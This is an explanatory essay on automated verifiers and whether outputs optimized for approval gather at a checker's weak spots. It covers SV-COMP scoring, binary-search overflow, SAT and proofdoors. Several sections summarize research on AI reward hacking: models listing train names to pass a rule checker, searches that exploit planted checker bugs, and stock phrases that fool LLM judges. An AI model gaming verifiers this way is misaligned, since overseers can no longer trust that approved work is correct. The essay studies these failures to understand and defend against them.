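# Optimized Submissions and Fixed Verifiers: Do Outputs Drift to What the Checker Handles Worst?

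## Verifiers, verdicts and the work they are measured on

Automated verification uses a procedure, usually a computer program, to decide whether a piece of work meets a stated requirement. Compilers check the types in a program this way, and software companies run test suites on each change before releasing it. Developers of language models also use it for training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each output and its verdict is the reward. People who rely on a checker usually know how well it performs on work that people wrote. It is less clear whether it performs as well on work from an optimizer that is rewarded for each approval, because the optimizer's submissions may concentrate on the cases the checker handles worst.

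An *artifact* is what someone submits for approval, such as a program, a proof, a patch or an argument. The *submitter* is whoever or whatever produces it, including a model that developers train or sample against the verifier. A *verifier* is any procedure that returns a verdict on an artifact, and a *fixed* verifier stays the same while submitters optimize against it. The *specification* is the written statement of what an artifact must satisfy, and it may leave out something people care about. In the Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), an annual contest between checking tools, each task on a C program names one of six properties. A program can satisfy one property, such as "the program never calls this error function", and violate another, such as "no operation on signed integers overflows".

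A verdict is *accept*, *reject* or *unknown*. A *timeout* is an unknown that comes from running out of time or memory.

A verifier is *sound* if it makes no *false accepts*, meaning it never approves a flawed artifact. It is *complete* if it leaves no correct artifact unsettled. Either property is easy to achieve without the other, since a procedure that answers "unknown" to everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. On hard cases, a verifier has to give up one of the two. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) describes the same choice for algorithms in general, between one that is always correct but sometimes very slow and one that is always fast but sometimes wrong.

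SV-COMP assigns points to these outcomes. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) lists 2 points for a correct verdict that a program satisfies the property, 1 for a correctly reported violation, minus 16 for a false alarm and minus 32 for a wrong proof, which is a false accept. An unknown earns 0 (Beyer, 2024, *Software Verification and Witness Validation*). A guess therefore raises the expected score only if it is right more than 16 times in 17, so the scoring favors abstaining when a verdict is uncertain. False accepts still occur. UAutomizer, the overall winner for C programs in 2026, solved 16,550 tasks and produced 3 wrong proofs, while iekke, which came third on concurrent programs, solved 2,473 and produced 22.

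### Why finding a flaw is easier than excluding one

One example is enough to show that an artifact has a flaw. In a series on binary search for Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer gave readers five wrong versions of the program, and a single failing case was enough to show that each was wrong. For the sixth version, which was correct to the best of his knowledge, he asked readers for an argument.

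Many clean artifacts have a short argument of this kind, but nobody has found a proof method that gives every clean artifact one. Complexity theorists describe the situation with two classes of yes-or-no questions. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, and coNP contains those for which every "no" does. "Does this program go wrong on some input of at most this size?" is in NP, provided the program runs quickly, because the bad input is the evidence. "Is this program free of such flaws?" swaps the answers, so it is in coNP. Most theorists expect that the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do, then under any fixed proof system some clean artifacts have no short proof of being clean. Without the limit on input size, no procedure can settle the question for every program.

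SV-COMP's rules reflect the difference. A tool must usually back its verdict with a *witness*, a file of evidence that a second program, the validator, examines. The validator gets 1.5 minutes of processor time for evidence of a flaw and 5 minutes for evidence of correctness. For some C programs, including those in the categories built around arrays and floating-point numbers, the competition supports a format for evidence of a flaw but none for evidence of correctness.

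### Turning the search for a flaw into a formula

Many verifiers therefore search for a flaw and accept the artifact only if the search rules one out. They convert the search into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. The variables describe an input and every intermediate value of a run. The formula requires that the specification permits the input, each step follows from the one before, and the result violates the specification. It has a solution exactly when a flaw exists, and the solution contains the input that triggers the flaw. Because a formula is finite, the verifier has to copy each loop a fixed number of times, and the check does not cover longer runs without a separate argument.

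Binary search provides a small example. The algorithm finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry and discarding the half that cannot contain the item, so it repeatedly computes the midpoint of two positions:

`mid = (lo + hi) / 2`

The midpoint should lie between the two positions. The formula for a flaw is then

$$0 \le lo \;\wedge\; lo \le hi \;\wedge\; mid = (lo + hi)/2 \;\wedge\; \neg\,(lo \le mid \le hi)$$

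Over the mathematical integers, it has no solution. If $lo \le hi$, then $2\,lo \le lo + hi \le 2\,hi$, so the midpoint lies between $lo$ and $hi$, even after rounding down. A verifier that treats integers as unbounded therefore accepts the line.

Signed integers on a computer commonly have 32 bits, which makes the largest value $2^{31} - 1$. If $lo = hi = 2^{30}$, the sum is $2^{31}$, one more than that. In Java the sum wraps round to $-2^{31}$, and half of that is $-2^{30}$, a negative position in the list. So the same formula has a solution when its variables range over 32-bit integers.

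To find that solution, a verifier replaces *lo* and *hi* with 64 true-or-false variables and writes the addition as a chain of 32 one-bit adders. Each bit of the sum is the exclusive-or of two input bits and a carry, and the next carry is true when at least two of those three are. The comparisons become similar small circuits. A SAT solver easily handles the resulting formula, which has a few hundred variables. SBV, a Haskell verification library, includes this midpoint as an example in its documentation and reports an addition overflow on it.

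Tools like SBV pass their formulas to an SMT solver, a program that extends SAT solving to arithmetic, arrays and other kinds of data. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026), which specifies the common language for these solvers, defines three answers. "Sat" means the solver found a solution, which for a flaw search is a reject. "Unsat" means it established that no solution exists, so the artifact is clean as far as the formula describes it. "Unknown" means the search was inconclusive, and a solver must return it if it reaches its resource limit without a result. The artifact may then be flawed or clean, and the time spent searching is not evidence either way.

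### Three weak spots

A *weak spot* is a set of artifacts on which the verifier times out, answers unknown or accepts wrongly. The midpoint can produce all three, given the right verifier. The usual repair of the line is

`mid = lo + (hi - lo) / 2`

which gives the same value in ordinary arithmetic and never passes through a number larger than *hi*.

A crude verifier tries every pair with $0 \le lo \le hi$ in order, a billion pairs a second. On the faulty line it reaches $lo = 1$, $hi = 2^{31} - 1$ after about $2^{32}$ pairs, a little over four seconds, and rejects. The repaired line has no failing pair, so the verifier would have to check all of the roughly $2^{61}$ pairs, which would take 73 years. With a 15-minute limit, it times out on a correct artifact and the verdict is unknown. A faster machine or a better search could turn that unknown into an accept, and a solver that reasons about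 the bits instead of listing pairs does so with little computation.

An incomplete method can fail no matter how much time it has. Interval analysis, which some SV-COMP tools use among other techniques, keeps only the smallest and largest possible value of each variable. For the repaired line, it starts with *lo* and *hi* each somewhere between 0 and $2^{31} - 1$. Half the difference can then be as large as $2^{30} - 1$, and adding a large *lo* gives an upper bound well past the 32-bit limit. The true sum never exceeds *hi*, but the method doesn't track the relation between the two variables, so it cannot rule out an overflow and answers unknown within microseconds. Barrett and colleagues distinguish the two causes of an unknown answer. A solver can give "memout" as its reason when memory ran out, or "incomplete" when its method does not cover that class of formulas.

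The *unmodeled case* is a real behaviour that the specification or the verifier's model leaves out, so the verifier cannot detect a flaw there. The verifier with unbounded integers, for example, misses the overflow of 32-bit signed integers at $2^{31}$. It promptly accepts the program with a proof that is valid only for unbounded integers, and nothing in the verdict marks it as doubtful.

Bloch (2006) recounts in *Extra, Extra* that Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct in his book *Programming Pearls* and then tested it, but an overflow bug escaped detection for two decades. Bloch's own version in Java's standard library had the same bug for about nine years, until it broke someone's program. According to Meyer, Bentley's original article conceded that the proof was unfinished by some standards, and asked how one would show the absence of run-time errors such as word overflow. Bloch's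 first fix for C was also wrong, because it added two signed numbers and relied on the result of an overflow, which the C standard leaves undefined. He corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out. Any verifier for C has to adopt some interpretation of the language, and Beyer and Strejček describe a clear formal semantics as "painfully missing for languages like C and Java".

### What happens to an unknown

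The *gate rule* determines what happens to an artifact without a verdict at the point where approval counts, such as a merge into a code base or a reward during training. There are three possible rules.

- *Pass it.* Correct artifacts are never held up, but every flawed artifact that stalls the verifier gets through as well. For the submitter a timeout is then worth as much as an accept.
- *Refuse it.* Stalling gains nothing. The cost falls on correct artifacts that the verifier cannot settle, such as the repaired midpoint under interval analysis.
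- *Send it to a further check.* A slower verifier, a second method or a human reviewer takes over. This costs time and labour, and the further check has weak spots of its own. One variant asks the submitter for a proof that a simple proof checker can confirm.

The choice matters a great deal for timeouts and incomplete methods, but it has no effect on an unmodeled case, because the verifier accepts the submission and the gate rule never applies.

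### Who chose the inputs

*Typical-case tractability* is the observation that verifiers quickly settle most instances met in practice, although the worst instances defeat them. The usual explanation is that the problems people pose have regularities. A typical-case figure is the share of a human-written collection that the verifier settles within a time limit. SV-COMP publishes such figures every year, allowing each run 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory. In 2026 the best tool for error reachability, CPAchecker, solved 8,053 of 14,375 tasks, or 56%. The best tool for signed overflow, UParalizer, solved 6,700 of 8,218, or 82%, without a false alarm or a wrong proof. Both tools left many tasks unsolved, even though the tasks are public and the developers could study them beforehand.

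The percentage of tasks a verifier solves depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The results page of SV-COMP (2026) shows that 6,232 of the 8,218 overflow tasks, about three quarters, come from a single suite called Juliet. Within error reachability, CPAchecker earned 927 of 929 possible points on product lines and 327 of 1,951 on hardware designs, with the same machine and time limit. Doubling the number of hardware tasks would lower its share of solved tasks even if the tool stayed the same.

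Bogdanov and Trevisan build this dependence into their definitions. In their theory, tractability on average belongs to a problem together with a probability distribution over its inputs, and an algorithm counts as efficient when its "bad" inputs, those on which it is slow or wrong, are improbable under that distribution. For a verifier, a distribution $D$ of artifacts and a time limit $T$, the quantity is

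$$s(D, T) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\text{the verifier settles } x \text{ within } T]$$

and a published figure estimates it for one particular $D$. Theory also limits how rare the bad inputs can be. Hemaspaandra and Williams (2012), in *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms*, explain that a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem (one at least as hard as everything in NP, as SAT is) cannot fail on only polynomially many inputs of each length unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a fast exact algorithm. This holds too for algorithms that never err but may answer "Don't Know". The failures can still be a vanishing share of all inputs, because the number of inputs grows exponentially with length, and the theorem gives no recipe for locating them.

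An input can be rare under one distribution and common under another. About half of all pairs of non-negative 32-bit integers overflow when added, which triggers the midpoint flaw. The inputs programmers supplied rarely triggered it, because it needs a list of more than a billion entries, and Bloch says such lists were inconceivable in the 1980s.

In SV-COMP, most of the adaptation consists of verifiers adapting to the tasks. Anyone can contribute a task. During a training phase, the organizers run each tool on the collection and return the results, and the teams repair their tools and resubmit. This took 7.5 million verification runs in the 2026 edition. Tools earn points, but task authors get none, even for a task that no tool can solve. By contrast, a submitter who benefits from approval has an incentive to adapt submissions to the verifier, so $s(D, T)$ must be measured separately for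 the artifacts that such a submitter produces.

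## The view that optimized submissions gather at the verifier's weak spots

Anyone who needs an approved artifact can keep submitting until the verifier accepts one. Programmers do this on a small scale when they edit code until the tests pass, and a language model can make thousands of attempts at a single task. If the task is hard, retrying is enough to fill the approved work with flawed artifacts, even when the submitter isn't trying to deceive the verifier and learns nothing from its verdicts.

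### Resubmitting until approval

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt is correct and the verifier accepts it, and let $q$ be the chance that an attempt is flawed and the verifier accepts it anyway. Every other attempt ends in a reject or an unknown, and the submitter tries again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the first approval comes on attempt $k$ and goes to a flawed artifact is $(1-p-q)^{k-1}q$. The sum over all $k$ is the flawed share of approved work:

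$$\sum_{k \ge 1} (1-p-q)^{k-1}\,q \;=\; \frac{q}{p+q}$$

On average the submitter needs $1/(p+q)$ attempts. With $q = 0.001$, the results for four levels of difficulty are:

| Chance of a correct, accepted attempt ($p$) | Average attempts until approval | Flawed share of approved work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 91 | 9.1% |
| 0.001 | 500 | 50% |
| 0.000001 | 999 | 99.9% |

The verifier is the same in every row, and only the task gets harder. Someone who audited approvals on the easiest task would find two flawed artifacts in a thousand and reasonably trust the verifier. On the hardest task, only one approval in a thousand would be correct.

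Keeping $q$ constant is a small simplification, because easy tasks produce fewer flawed attempts. If a verifier accepts one flawed attempt in a thousand, $q$ is $0.0005$ when half the attempts are correct and almost exactly $0.001$ when hardly any are. Between these two cases, the flawed share of accepted attempts rises from 0.1% to 99.9%.

*Odds Law* (2026) puts the same relation in terms of odds. The odds that an approved artifact is correct equal the odds before the check, multiplied by the rate at which the verifier accepts correct artifacts and divided by the rate at which it accepts flawed ones. A verifier that accepts every correct artifact and one flawed artifact in a thousand multiplies the odds by 1,000. If one attempt in a million is correct, about one approved artifact in a thousand will be correct. The formula assumes that, among correct artifacts and among flawed ones, the verifier's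 errors are unrelated to how the submitter works. A submitter who looks for those errors breaks the assumption and gets a smaller multiplier.

The argument also depends on $q$ not falling along with $p$. *Variation in Verification* (2025) supports this for language models that act as verifiers. On harder problems, they recognized fewer of the correct answers, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend. The verifiers tended to work out their own answer and compare, and on the hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in that reference answer. Difficulty therefore lowers $p$ in two ways, because the submitter produces fewer correct answers and the verifier approves a smaller fraction of them. The finding doesn't carry over directly to test suites, which don't work out reference answers. Their $q$ could rise with difficulty if harder programming tasks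 have more edge cases that the tests leave out.

Results from research mathematics suggest how small $p$ can get. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI system screened 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and human experts evaluated the results. They counted 13 as addressed. For eight of these, the system had found an existing solution in the literature. The solutions to the other five, 0.7% of the list, seemed to be new. These figures are per problem, so the chance that a single attempt succeeds may be much lower.

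Research on software repair has measured how common correct patches are and how common wrong patches that pass the tests are. Generate-and-validate systems create many candidate patches for a faulty program and keep those that pass its tests. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) reports that the search space for a given defect typically held no more than one correct patch. Patches that merely passed the tests were ten to a thousand times as common, depending on the strength of the test suite. A system that picked one of the passing patches at random would pick a wrong one about 90% of the time in the best case and up to 99.9% in the worst. This would happen even though nobody had trained the systems against the tests, because wrong patches that passed were far more common than correct ones.

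### What stronger pressure does to a yes/no reward

For a single task with a yes/no reward, optimizing harder for approval does not necessarily increase the flawed share.

Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the submitter produces artifact $x$ before any optimization. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if the verifier accepts $x$ and 0 otherwise, so that an unknown counts the same as a reject. The standard idealization of optimization pressure reweights the starting distribution:

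$$\pi_\beta(x) = \frac{\pi(x)\,e^{\beta V(x)}}{Z_\beta}, \qquad Z_\beta = (p+q)\,e^{\beta} + (1-p-q)$$

$\beta$ sets the strength of the pressure, and $Z_\beta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that this distribution is the only one that maximizes the average reward minus $1/\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi$. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and developers often penalize it when training language models.

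Reweighting multiplies the probability of every accepted artifact, correct or flawed, by the same factor $e^\beta/Z_\beta$. The chance of a correct accept becomes $p\,e^\beta/Z_\beta$ and the chance of a false accept becomes $q\,e^\beta/Z_\beta$, so the ratio of false to correct accepts stays $q/p$ for every $\beta$.

On the hardest task in the table, the verifier accepts 0.1% of outputs before optimization and 52% with $\beta = 7$. In both cases, 999 of every 1,000 accepted outputs are flawed. Optimization raises the number of false accepts about five hundredfold, which is serious for anyone who uses the output, but it doesn't change the proportion of accepted outputs that are flawed.

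In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) analyzes what happens as optimization pressure grows without bound. The reweighted distribution approaches the starting distribution restricted to accepted outputs, which is also what resubmitting until approval produces. The KL divergence of this limit from the starting distribution is $-\log(p+q)$, about 10 bits on the hardest task and 1 bit on the easiest. Diverging further doesn't increase the reward.

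### What raises the flawed share

Pressure does change the proportions when tasks of different difficulty are pooled. Suppose half the tasks have $p = 0.5$, half have $p = 0.000001$, and $q$ is 0.001 throughout. With one attempt per task, nearly all approvals come from the easy half, and 0.4% of the approved work is flawed. If the submitter instead retries every task until the verifier approves something, each half supplies the same number of approvals, and 50% of the approved work is flawed. The ratio on each task is unchanged, but the hard tasks now make up a much larger share of the approvals. Developers who assign harder tasks as a model improves have a similar effect, because they keep lowering $p$.

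A graded reward can shift the ratio of flawed to correct work within a single task. Suppose a judge scores artifacts from 0 to 1, giving 0.9 to a typical correct artifact and 1.0 to a flawed one that happens to suit the judge. The reweighting then multiplies the ratio by $e^{0.1\beta}$. If there is initially one flawed artifact per 500 correct ones, the flawed share rises to 23% at $\beta = 50$ and 98% at $\beta = 100$. If the correct artifacts scored higher, the same reweighting would shrink the flawed share toward zero. A yes/no verdict becomes a grade when a developer adds partial credit for passing some of the tests, or a deduction for length.

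El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the general case of optimizing a measure that differs from the true goal by some discrepancy. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy's distribution, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Excessive optimization is useless for the goal in some cases and harmful in others, and harm is more likely when the tail is long.

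Actual training also departs from the reweighting formula. A model adjusts its parameters in small steps, and each step strengthens what the model has recently produced and the verifier has accepted. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work this out for a model with one prompt and three possible responses, one correct, one flawed but accepted, and one rejected. The model keeps an adjustable score for each response and turns the scores into probabilities. Under continuous gradient ascent on the verifier's reward, the ratio changes at the rate

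$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{p} = (1-p-q)(q-p)$$

Whichever of the two accepted responses the model produces more often becomes more common relative to the other, because training reinforces it more often. With $q = 0.001$, training reduces the flawed share if $p = 0.5$ and increases it if $p = 0.000001$.

Their general result covers any model with smoothly adjustable parameters, provided the verifier accepts every correct response. Let $s_F$, $s_C$ and $s_N$ be the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of flawed accepted, correct, and rejected responses, and let $h = q/(p+q)$. The flawed share grows exactly when

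$$(s_F - s_C)\cdot(s_C - s_N) \;+\; h\,\lVert s_F - s_C\rVert^2 \;>\; 0$$

The second term, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is never negative and increases with the flawed share, so growth in that share can cause further growth. They call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when an update toward correct responses and away from rejected ones also favors flawed responses over correct ones. If it is negative enough, the flawed share shrinks. In their simulations with a simple policy, approval rose whether the flawed share started at 10%, 30% or 50%. Correctness improved in the 10% run, improved for a while and then fell in the 30% run, and fell throughout the recorded interval in the 50% run.

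The one-prompt calculation extends to a trick that works on many tasks. Suppose there are $N$ similar tasks, each with its own correct solution and its own score for that solution, while the trick has one score that all tasks share. Training on the average reward updates the trick's score on every task and each solution's score on only one. The rate becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{p} = (1-p-q)\left(q-\frac{p}{N}\right)$$

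With 1,000 tasks, $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.001$, the trick gains on correct solutions even though they are ten times as common on every task. This case is extreme because it assumes that learning to solve one task doesn't help with the others. If skill carried over as fully as the trick does, $p/N$ would go back to $p$ and correct solutions would gain on the trick instead. How far outputs drift in practice therefore depends on whether shortcuts generalize better than skill.

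*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) documents a trick of this kind. Each task describes some trains and labels them eastbound or westbound, and the model has to write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car." The verifier only checks that the rule gives the listed trains their correct labels. A model can therefore skip the search for a rule and list the eastbound trains by name, which works on any task of this form, however complicated the true rule is. Across the models examined, 40 such shortcuts appeared in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones, as one would expect if $p$ falls as tasks get harder and the trick works equally well at every level.

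A model's structure can also determine which accepted outputs it produces after optimization. Dymetman gives an example with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a verifier that accepts a sequence if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 sequences pass. His model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it cannot represent the starting distribution restricted to those nine. When optimized at $\beta = 10$, it put 97% of its probability on 0, 0, 0. His verifier makes no errors, but with a faulty verifier the same collapse could settle on a flawed output, making nearly all the approved work flawed whatever the initial ratio of $q$ to $p$. A trick that works across many problems is a likely candidate, because it is simpler to represent than thousands of separate solutions.

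### Selection and deliberate search

The process described so far is selection. The submitter produces artifacts, the verifier's approval decides which ones survive or become more frequent, and nobody has to intend a flawed result. This process may also leave no trace in the training data. Moya and colleagues prove that a complete record of prompts, responses and verdicts looks the same whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are flawed. The training procedure uses only the verdicts, so it runs identically in both cases. Telling them apart requires outside information about correctness, such as an audit of accepted responses.

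In deliberate search, the submitter uses verdicts, or knowledge of how the verifier works, to decide what to try next. Finding a false accept by luck takes about $1/q$ attempts, or 1,000 if $q = 0.001$. If the submitter can reuse the flaw, each later task takes one attempt. When $p = 0.5$, honest work takes about two attempts per task, so the search saves attempts overall only after roughly 1,000 tasks. When $p = 0.000001$, honest work takes about a million attempts per task, so the search saves attempts on the first one.

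Feedback can make the initial search far shorter. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote checkers for math answers and for structured commands to software tools, and planted realistic bugs in them, such as accepting the first number anywhere in a response. A search using only the rewards and a fixed pool of response templates found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials on math and 98 of 100 on tool commands, and within four queries in every trial. The pool already contained suitable responses, so these counts show how quickly feedback locates a known kind of bug. A submitter who had to invent the exploit would need longer.

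Language models that serve as judges have weak spots that random inputs would rarely hit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which a single symbol or a stock opening phrase was enough to get a judge's approval. Such inputs raised the average false-accept rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. In another experiment, a search through a judge's own output distribution found tokens that pushed the rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, but that figure is an upper bound. With more realistic additions to the text, the rate was between 27.5% and 58% for judges based on Llama and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma. These are all older models, and their results vary so widely that one judge's false-accept rate doesn't reliably predict another's.

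Selection alone can only increase the frequency of artifacts that the submitter already produces, so a large enough sample of first attempts will include whatever selection later amplifies. (The section "What do statistics from human-written work predict?" discusses how well such a sample predicts later failures.) Deliberate search can find artifacts that would almost never appear in that sample. Reinforcement learning begins as selection but can become close to search. As the model's distribution shifts, outputs that were once very rare become common, and the model then samples variations on them that it would hardly ever have produced at the start.

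### Where this sits among the kinds of Goodhart's law

*Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Here, the regularity is that approved work is usually correct. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and the argument about verifiers involves all of them to some degree.

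Resubmitting until approval is a case of *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. In the example from *Embedded Agency*, a basketball team that drafts on height alone will end up with some tall players who play badly. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest kind to beat because Bayes' rule gives the correction, but the rule corrects only beliefs. Someone who knows $p$ and $q$ can work out that an approval on the hardest task means very little, but still doesn't have a correct artifact.

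The *extremal* kind occurs when optimization pushes submissions into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Bloch's binary search failed once lists grew beyond the lengths it handled reliably. Similarly, graded rewards and long training runs can push submissions outside the range of human-written work. *Embedded Agency* stresses that such failures are hard to anticipate because behaviour can change abruptly.

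In the *causal* kind, the link breaks when whoever relies on the measure intervenes. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that the measure and the goal may be related without one causing the other, so intervening on the measure fails to improve the goal. Passing tests and correct code often go together because careful programmers produce both. A company that starts to pay for passing tests will get more of them, but they may no longer come from careful work.

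The *adversarial* kind involves an agent whose goals differ from those of the person using the measure, and deliberate search against a verifier is a clear example. Trained models are a less clear case, because gradient ascent can spread the shared trick across a thousand tasks as effectively as an adversary would, without any agent that wants the verifier to fail. The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is very broad and that its definition refers to agents, while the regressional and extremal ones are statistical, although the author has since largely accepted the second point.

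### What would make the argument fail

If the submitter cannot reach a weak spot, then $q = 0$ and the flawed share is zero however small $p$ gets. The weak spot may still exist, as long as it lies outside everything the submitter produces, including after training or search. The stricter checkers that Ray built alongside the buggy ones yielded no exploits in 100 trials per family, though Ray notes that this result covers only the cases he generated. In some of his experiments the strict checker was also the standard of correctness, so a zero there is unsurprising. Helff and colleagues similarly blocked the trick with the trains by renaming the trains before checking the rule, so that a list of the old names fails.

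Even a very small $q$ might not be enough. To keep the flawed share below 1%, $q$ has to be below $p/99$. With $p = 0.000001$, that allows about one false accept in a hundred million attempts. If a verifier rejects all $n$ independently chosen flawed artifacts in a test, the usual 95% upper bound on its false-accept rate is about $3/n$, so showing a rate that low would take about 300 million flawed artifacts. For the hardest tasks, confidence in a verifier has to come largely from how it works, which is part of the appeal of small proof checkers such as the one in Lean, a system for writing machine-checked mathematics.

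Whether timeouts let flawed work through depends on the gate rule. Suppose the verifier is sound ($q = 0$), one attempt in a million is correct and accepted, and one in a hundred is flawed and makes the verifier time out. If the gate passes unknowns, 99.99% of the work that gets through is flawed, and if it refuses them, none is. The reweighting formula also gives unknowns a reward of 0, so optimization makes timeouts rarer, by a factor of about 550 on the easiest task in the table at $\beta = 7$. When the gate refuses unknowns, optimization therefore moves submissions away from inputs that make the verifier time out, and only false accepts can draw them toward its weak spots.

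Refusing the unknowns can raise the flawed share, because it also holds back correct artifacts. Suppose $p$ and $q$ are both 0.001 and another 0.009 of attempts are correct but time out. The flawed share is 9% if the unknowns are passed and 50% if they are refused. Refusing helps when the unknowns contain a larger proportion of flawed artifacts than the accepts do, and a verifier's published success rate is not enough to tell whether they do.

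## The view that checking stays easy in practice

The argument that submissions drift toward a verifier's weak spots depends on submitters being able to reach them. On a rival view, practical work rarely comes near a verifier's hard cases, and optimization need not change that. The main evidence comes from SAT solvers, which many verifiers rely on. SAT is NP-complete, so most theorists doubt that any method is fast on every formula. Engineers nevertheless use SAT solvers on large formulas with great success, and Hemaspaandra and Williams cite the validation of parts of Intel's Core i7 processor as an example.

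### How solving time grows

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, measured how solving time grows with the size of practical formulas. They took 766 problems from a benchmark suite for hardware verification. Each problem asks whether a circuit can reach a forbidden state within $K$ steps, and its formula contains one copy of the circuit per step. They generated the formulas for every $K$ from 1 to 100, ran the solver CaDiCaL on all 76,600, and fitted a curve to each problem's solving times.

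| Growth of solving time with $K$ | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 333 | 43% |
| Faster than linear, but polynomial | 268 | 35% |
| Exponential | 148 | 19% |
| Unclassified | 17 | 2% |

In the linear group, checking 100 steps takes about twice as long as checking 50. If an exponential problem's time doubled every five steps, checking 100 would take about a thousand times as long as checking 50. Deeper checks therefore stay practical for most of these circuits but quickly become impractical for about a fifth of them. Zhang and colleagues found no obvious difference between the groups in how the formulas are written.

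They switched off some of the solver's standard features, including formula simplification before and during the search, so the shares could differ for a solver in normal use. A curve fitted up to 100 steps also can't establish what happens at 1,000.

### Structure in practical formulas

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver assigns values to variables one at a time and follows the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it works out which assignments caused it and adds a clause, a condition that rules out that combination. It then undoes some assignments and continues. The method is fast when a modest number of learned clauses rules out an enormous number of assignments.

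Hemaspaandra and Williams point out that solvers of this type need exponential time on formulas built from randomly chosen clauses, so practical formulas must have some structure that random ones lack. Researchers have proposed several candidates for that structure.

- *Clause-to-variable ratio.* This predicts difficulty for random formulas, but *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) reports that the difficulty of industrial formulas is largely unrelated to it.
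- *Treewidth.* This measures how far the connections between variables are from forming a tree. If it is low, an algorithm can solve the formula piece by piece. Such an algorithm would scale linearly with $K$ on all 766 hardware problems, because each formula is a chain of copies. CaDiCaL scaled linearly on fewer than half, so treewidth doesn't explain its speed.
- *Community structure.* Variables in practical formulas tend to form clusters with few connections between them. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) found strong clustering in most application benchmarks and none in random formulas. But Zhang and colleagues found it equally in the linear and the exponential group, and *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) had already concluded on theoretical grounds that it may not be an adequate explanation by itself.
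- *Backdoors.* A backdoor is a set of variables whose values, once fixed, leave a formula that a fast method can settle. In 2012, Hemaspaandra and Williams could cite many practical formulas with very small backdoors. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* now reports that industrial formulas often have large ones, and that their size is only weakly related to solving time.
- *Compressibility.* Practical formulas are the output of programs that translate repetitive designs, so a short description can generate them. Hemaspaandra and Williams proposed this as a partial explanation and also gave a counterexample. The pigeonhole formulas claim that $n+1$ pigeons fit into $n$ holes with one pigeon in each. They are extremely repetitive, and CDCL solvers still struggle with them unless they use special techniques for symmetry.

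The candidate that best fits the hardware data is the *proofdoor*, introduced in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*. Suppose a formula $F$ has no solution, and split it into consecutive chunks $A_1, \dots, A_K$, such as the steps of a circuit. A proofdoor is a sequence of summaries $I_1, \dots, I_{K-1}$ with

$$I_{j-1} \wedge A_j \Rightarrow I_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad I_j \wedge A_{j+1} \wedge \dots \wedge A_K \ \text{ has no solution}$$

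where $I_0$ is empty and each $I_j$ mentions only variables that the chunks before and after it share. Once the solver has derived $I_j$, it no longer needs the first $j$ chunks.

Suppose a circuit has a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step, and the odd numbers are forbidden states. The summary "the last bit is 0" is enough to rule out the forbidden states after every step, however long the run. For another circuit, the shortest summary that works might have to list a huge number of reachable states.

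A proofdoor is *small* if each summary has at most on the order of $n$ clauses, where $n$ is the number of variables, and if both a measure of each chunk's complexity and the number of earlier summary clauses needed to derive each new one grow only like $\log n$. A formula with a small proofdoor has a proof of polynomial size, and an idealized CDCL solver finds it efficiently. Zhang and colleagues found that on the problems with linear growth, the solver usually built small proofdoors one summary after another. On the exponential ones, the proofdoors they sampled grew exponentially, and the solver typically didn't derive them in order.

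The two papers come from the same research group, and the evidence on real circuits is correlational, though one experiment goes further. When Zhang and colleagues scrambled formulas from the linear group, the solver's initial variable ordering led to larger proofdoors and solving took longer. Scrambling doesn't change the logical problem, so part of the ease came from the original layout.

### Authors who have a reason

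The example of the counter suggests why human work might have this structure. The circuit's designer trusts it because the counter stays even, and that fact is also the summary the solver needs. Similarly, a programmer who writes a loop usually has some reason to believe it works. The reason has to be short enough to keep in mind, so it tends to involve a few variables at a time and to stay the same from one pass to the next. A verifier that searches for a short argument will then often find one.

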